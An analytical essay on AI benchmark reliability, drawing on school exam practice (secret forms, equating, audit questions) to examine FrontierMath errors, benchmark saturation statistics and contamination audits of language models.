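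In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). An error rate that high could account for all of the problems that had seemed out of reach.

Mantell and Stewart report that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87 per cent on the main set and 88 on the hardest problems. The old benchmark had therefore ranked the models' mathematical ability reasonably well but measured its level poorly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one public problem that several models had solved correctly as printed, although the question contained a mistake.

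### Which changes are worth making

Benchmark makers should check the questions first, because no scoring rule can fix a question whose answer key is wrong. Checking also takes much less work now that models can search for errors, although people still need to confirm what the models find. Benchmark makers should repeat the check after every correction.

The rules for writing school test questions are a good checklist for benchmark authors, but they are less suitable for comparing benchmarks. Automatic judges apply them unreliably, and some flaws matter far more than others. For example, a second right answer can ruin a question, while answer options in the wrong order may do no harm.

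The traditional guessing penalty is of little use in benchmarks. Stated confidence thresholds are more promising, especially for models that will give advice without anyone checking it. Results are best reported at several thresholds, alongside ordinary accuracy, because a single score can't show whether a model knows little or is merely cautious. Developers could also train models to say "I don't know" to questions that look like a benchmark's, so good behaviour on the benchmark would still need to be confirmed in ordinary use.

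Free answers are better when a question has one clear answer and the claim is about what a model can produce by itself. Multiple choice is still reasonable when the real task is to choose from a list. But a model that has memorised the answer to a published question will get it right in either format, no matter how well written the question is or how strict the penalty for a mistake.

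## Secret questions, fresh test forms and built-in audits

A model can memorise an answer only if the question, or something close to it, has reached its training data. Examination boards keep their questions secret and replace them regularly to stop pupils from memorising answers. Testing researchers have also proposed adding questions to exams to check whether preparation has inflated the rest of the score.

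### How examination boards protect their questions

An exam board usually sends out papers in sealed packets, has staff supervise the exam and collects the booklets afterwards. It also keeps a bank of more questions than one paper needs and uses it to assemble several versions of the test, called forms. A pupil who remembers a question can then help only friends whose form contains it.

New questions need a trial before they count towards a pupil's mark. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes how New York State tried out new questions in its mathematics tests. The state divided its schools into four representative groups. All pupils answered the same scored questions, but each group also answered different unscored ones.

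If pupils score higher on a new form, they may know more or the form may be easier. Boards separate these explanations by equating, which puts different forms on one scale. Most large-scale tests do this with anchor items, which appear on both forms, according to Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*. Suppose two years' pupils get these average results:

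| | Shared questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's pupils (form A) | 60% | 60% |
| This year's pupils (form B) | 65% | 70% |

This year's pupils did 5 points better on the shared questions, so they probably know more. But they did 10 points better on the others, so form B's other questions are probably about 5 points easier than form A's. The board therefore treats 75 per cent on those questions as equal to 70 per cent on form A's. (Real equating is more elaborate, because a form can be easier for weak pupils and no easier for strong ones.)

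The calculation goes wrong if the shared questions leak. Suppose this year's pupils know no more than last year's and the forms are equally hard, but many pupils have seen the shared questions. They get 70 per cent on those and 60 per cent on the rest. The board concludes that the pupils have improved by 10 points and that form B is 10 points harder, so it adds 10 points to everyone's score, which inflates marks even on questions that nobody had seen.

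Equating also works best when the forms are very similar, but that similarity makes the test easier to coach for. Koretz and Béguin cite researchers at the Educational Testing Service who worked on templates for producing interchangeable near-copies of a question. Those researchers studied mathematics questions for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. They found that close variants of a question people had already seen were generally easier for them than questions with the same mathematics in a different style.

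### When the test-taker is a model

When outside testers send questions to a commercial model, its developer receives them and could train on them, whereas a pupil leaves the exam room without the paper. Testers can avoid this risk if they can download the model and run it themselves. Otherwise, they need an agreement with the developer or enough questions to use each one only once.

A developer can also test many versions of a model and release the one that scores best. If 20 equally able versions take a secret test and chance moves each score by about two points, the best will score nearly four points above the average. The developer gains those points without seeing the questions, so whoever runs a secret test needs to limit the number of attempts.

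Benchmark-adjacent training can prepare a model for a whole style of question, including new questions in that style. A fresh test form written to the same plan as the old one therefore has the same weakness as the parallel form in the 1991 school audit.

Equating, however, is easier with models in one respect, because a downloaded model can take both editions of a benchmark unchanged, whereas pupils learn between one year's test and the next. This means the editions don't need to share any questions. If a group of older models averages 60 per cent on the old edition and 52 on the new one, the new one is about 8 points harder for models at that level. This works only if the older models did not train on the old edition. Otherwise, their inflated scores on it will make the new one look harder than it is.

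### Sixty benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, tested whether secrecy and other common safeguards keep a benchmark useful for longer. They examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, which they define as the point where the top models' scores can't be told apart statistically and are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow.

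Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The researchers count an index of 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks, which keep their test questions hidden, were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that hiding the questions does not by itself prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, or eight according to an earlier version of the paper. If secrecy halved the saturation rate from 50 per cent to 25, at least two in a sample of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and secrecy would seem to make no difference.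 The study could therefore easily have missed a large protective effect.

Open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, but this is partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions make the standard error smaller, so the same gap gives a lower index.

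The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated that error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth 98.2. The saturation index is 0.92 (very high) if the 500 problems are treated as about 22, but 0.14 (low) if all 500 are counted. Counting every question hardly changed the order of the 60 benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent kept the same saturation label. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

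### Saturation and inflation

Scores on a saturated benchmark may be accurate even though nobody can use them to rank the models. If five models have all learned to solve 98 per cent of school mathematics problems, they will all score about 98 per cent on a secret test of such problems. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be a sign of real mastery and call it neutral in itself.

Scores can also be inflated without being saturated. Suppose five models can each solve 70 per cent of the problems, but one has memorised many answers and scores 90. The benchmark now appears to separate the models well, and its saturation index is lower than it would be without the leak. The comparison of public and private benchmarks therefore tests how long a benchmark can rank the best models, not whether hidden questions prevent memorisation.

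The effect of age is similarly hard to interpret. About 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those over five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to the same benchmark brings scores together, although they acknowledge that their analysis can't identify the cause. Better models would also eventually master an old benchmark they had never seen.

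The index doesn't measure whether a benchmark has reached its limit either, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The top models may all score about 40 per cent, for example, because they lack the same skill. The researchers call this stagnation, and it can end when a new kind of model outscores the others. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides on the study give the first version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, as an example.

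### Benchmarks that change regularly

Some benchmarks add or replace questions regularly so that models are less likely to have trained on them. The EvalEval study gives detailed results for two of them. LiveBench, which covers several subjects, had an index of 0.99, and LiveCodeBench, which covers programming, had an index of 0.77.

On LiveBench, the top five models were within 1.1 points of one another at about 79 per cent, which the researchers attribute to stagnation. Counting all 1,000 questions instead of √1,000 lowers the index only to about 0.70, so the models really were hard to separate. On LiveCodeBench, the top five spanned 3.9 points, or nearly three standard errors when all 1,000 questions are counted. The index then falls almost to zero, so its scores could probably still be used to distinguish the best model from the fifth.

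Neither result shows whether new questions reduced inflation. The study also recorded each benchmark's features only once, so it could not show how scores changed after an update. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates, because developers can more easily optimise a model for a benchmark that stays the same. That reasoning is sensible, but their statistics don't test it.

A better test would compare a model's accuracy on questions written before and after its training cutoff. The later questions might be harder, so older models should answer both sets too. If the new model's accuracy drops much more than theirs on the later questions, it has probably memorised some of the earlier ones.

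### Audit questions inside the live test

Koretz and Béguin point out that a suitable audit test often doesn't exist, and that when one does, it is rarely on the same scale as the main test and pupils may not try as hard on it. They instead propose self-monitoring assessments, which put the audit questions inside the live exam.

They blame inflation mainly on patterns that recur from one form to the next. For example, the straight-line graphs on a test might always slope upwards, even though the direction doesn't matter for what the test is meant to measure. One preparation book for the Massachusetts state test advised pupils to memorise two sets of side lengths for right-angled triangles, 3-4-5 and 5-12-13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally had whole-number answers. A pupil who followed this advice could answer the usual question without learning the theorem.

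Koretz and Béguin describe the problem with two kinds of weight. The score, ζ, depends on many separate parts of a pupil's performance, each written πᵢ. The test weight of a part is how much the score rises when that part improves:

λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

A topic's test weight is how much it affects the score, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Knowing the 3-4-5 triangle may have a noticeable test weight but almost no inference weight. A topic that never appears on the test has a test weight of zero, even if it is an important part of the subject. Scores become inflated when teaching follows the test weights instead of the inference weights.

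Audit questions break these patterns. A content audit question covers a relevant topic that the test usually omits. A style audit question covers a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form. For example, pupils might have to use Pythagoras' theorem and a calculator to find a length that isn't a whole number. Pupils who know the theorem should manage this, but those who only memorised the two triangles probably won't.

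### The New York pilots

Audit questions may simply be harder than the usual ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove inflation. Koretz and colleagues therefore compared the size of the gap between groups of pupils. They were most interested in "bubble students", who had scored just below the proficient level the year before. Teachers have a strong incentive to coach these pupils, because a small improvement can move them over the line. For example:

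| | Usual questions | Audit questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble students | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| Other pupils | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

Here the audit questions are harder for everyone, but the gap between usual and audit scores is 4 points larger for the bubble students, which suggests that coaching raised their scores on the usual questions more.

The researchers ran three trials with New York mathematics tests in three grades. In one, they added six audit questions to forms the state was using to try out new questions. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard. In another, they put up to four audit questions on each form of the live test, which gave them many more pupils but very few audit questions. The third trial was unplanned. New York had lengthened its tests and begun to cover standards it had previously left out, so the researchers used the questions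 on those standards as the audit. This gave them many pupils and more questions, but they had not chosen the questions themselves.

In many of the comparisons, the gap was related to bubble status or school poverty, as the researchers expected from earlier work on test preparation, but a number of others showed no relationship. Those null results are a concern because the researchers already knew that New York's scores were badly inflated, so the method should have detected inflation. In the first three years of the state's testing programme, its average eighth-grade mathematics score had risen nearly seven times as much as its NAEP score did over a similar period. Koretz and colleagues attribute the null results partly to the designs, which made inflation hard to detect, and call for more research on what makes a good audit question.

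Another weakness of the comparison is that the project had no true control condition, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), the US government's record of the grant for this research. The other pupils in New York also attended schools under pressure to raise scores. If coaching added 10 points to the bubble students' scores on the usual questions and 6 points to everyone else's, the comparison would find only the 4-point difference. The method can show whose scores are more inflated, but not how much scores are inflated across the whole state.

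### A comparison group for models

Benchmark makers could add audit questions too. A benchmark of school mathematics problems might include some with the unfamiliar settings of Factory-GSM, without labeling them. The model would answer both kinds with the same prompt, tools and time limit, which would remove some of the differences in procedure that make separate benchmarks hard to compare.

Evaluators would still need a model that had not been prepared for the usual questions. They could use one released before the benchmark existed, since its developer could not have trained it on that benchmark. But it will probably be weaker than current models, and weaker models may do disproportionately badly on unfamiliar questions. That would widen the older model's gap and hide inflation in the newer model's score. A fair comparison needs several older models of different abilities, so that evaluators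 can estimate how the gap normally changes as models improve.

Another option is to use models from developers who don't report results on the benchmark and so have less reason to prepare for it. Those developers may still have trained their models on the same web pages or question format. People are a poor substitute, since an audit question may be harder for people but easier for models for reasons unrelated to preparation.

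The best comparison is a copy of the same model trained without the benchmark-like material, as in the experiments by Thankaraj and colleagues. The two copies are similar in size and general ability, so a difference in the gap would be much easier to attribute to the extra training. New York could not compare its pupils with the same pupils uncoached, but an AI developer can train a second copy of a model, at least a small one. For commercial models, outsiders would need the developer to run the comparison or give them access to both copies.

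### An audit that adds noise

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* tries to detect contamination without new questions or a comparison group. The study tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. Each model served both as a "router", which passed on a version of the question, and as a "worker", which chose an answer after seeing only the router's version.

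In the clean condition, one router passed on the question as completely as possible. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each removed some useful information, reworded the question and added irrelevant material. The worker received all their versions together. The researchers argue that noise should not consistently improve a model's score. If it does, they think the altered versions have probably combined into cues that trigger recall of something in the model's training data.

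| Noisy routers | Models above their clean score | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 12 | 112 | 150 |
| 5 | 7 of 12 | 137 | 135 |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 150 | 110 |
| 9 | 8 of 12 | 180 | 116 |

The conditions differ in more than noise, because nine rewrites can contain more information than one copy. Suppose each noisy router omits an essential fact 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least one of nine rewrites will then keep the fact more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If a single clean copy keeps it 98 per cent of the time, the worker is more likely to receive the fact from the nine noisy versions, even if it has never seen the benchmark. The researchers allow for this effect in their theory but assume it is small.

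Their own results suggest otherwise. With one router on each side, which is the fairest comparison, noise worsened 38 more answers than it improved, out of 1,200. It improved clearly more than it worsened only when the worker had eight or nine versions to combine.

The count of models above their clean score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model is counted if it gets even one more question right, so nearly half would be counted by chance if noise had no effect. Each model's nine noisy results are also compared with the same clean run, so one unlucky clean run can produce nine apparent anomalies. This may have happened with Qwen3-Next-80B, the only model above its clean score in every noisy setting.

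Some scores suggest faults in the procedure. Qwen3.5-122B scored 39 per cent in the clean condition, zero with three to seven noisy routers, and 54 per cent with eight. A model guessing among ten options would get all 100 questions wrong about once in 38,000 attempts, so the program probably failed to obtain or read its answers. Qwen3.5-35B also scored zero three times, and got only 16 per cent in the clean condition but 42 per cent with nine noisy routers. Without these two models, the average gain with nine noisy routers is 2.7 points, compared with 5.3 for all 12 models.

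A fairer experiment would compare nine noisy versions with nine faithful copies and repeat the procedure on newly written questions. If noise helped just as much on the new questions, memory of the benchmark could not be the reason. The paper reports neither check, so its results don't show that any of the 12 models had a contaminated score.

### Which protections to use

Hidden questions are worth the trouble for any benchmark used to compare new models. The EvalEval study is not a good reason to publish them, since it measured saturation and included very few private benchmarks. But secrecy makes errors harder for outsiders to find, so benchmark makers should have independent reviewers check the questions and should publish each set once they retire it.

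Regularly renewing the questions protects against memorisation better than keeping them secret, because secrets can leak. A new edition should vary the style of its questions as well as their content, even though this makes equating scores across editions less precise. Benchmark makers can recover some of that precision by running the same older models on every edition.

Built-in audits have had mixed results in schools, but they could work better for AI, because a developer can train a comparison model without the suspect material. They are worth trying first on openly available models, where outsiders can repeat the comparison. The noise audit isn't ready for use, because it might lead a buyer to reject a model for making good use of several incomplete versions of a question.
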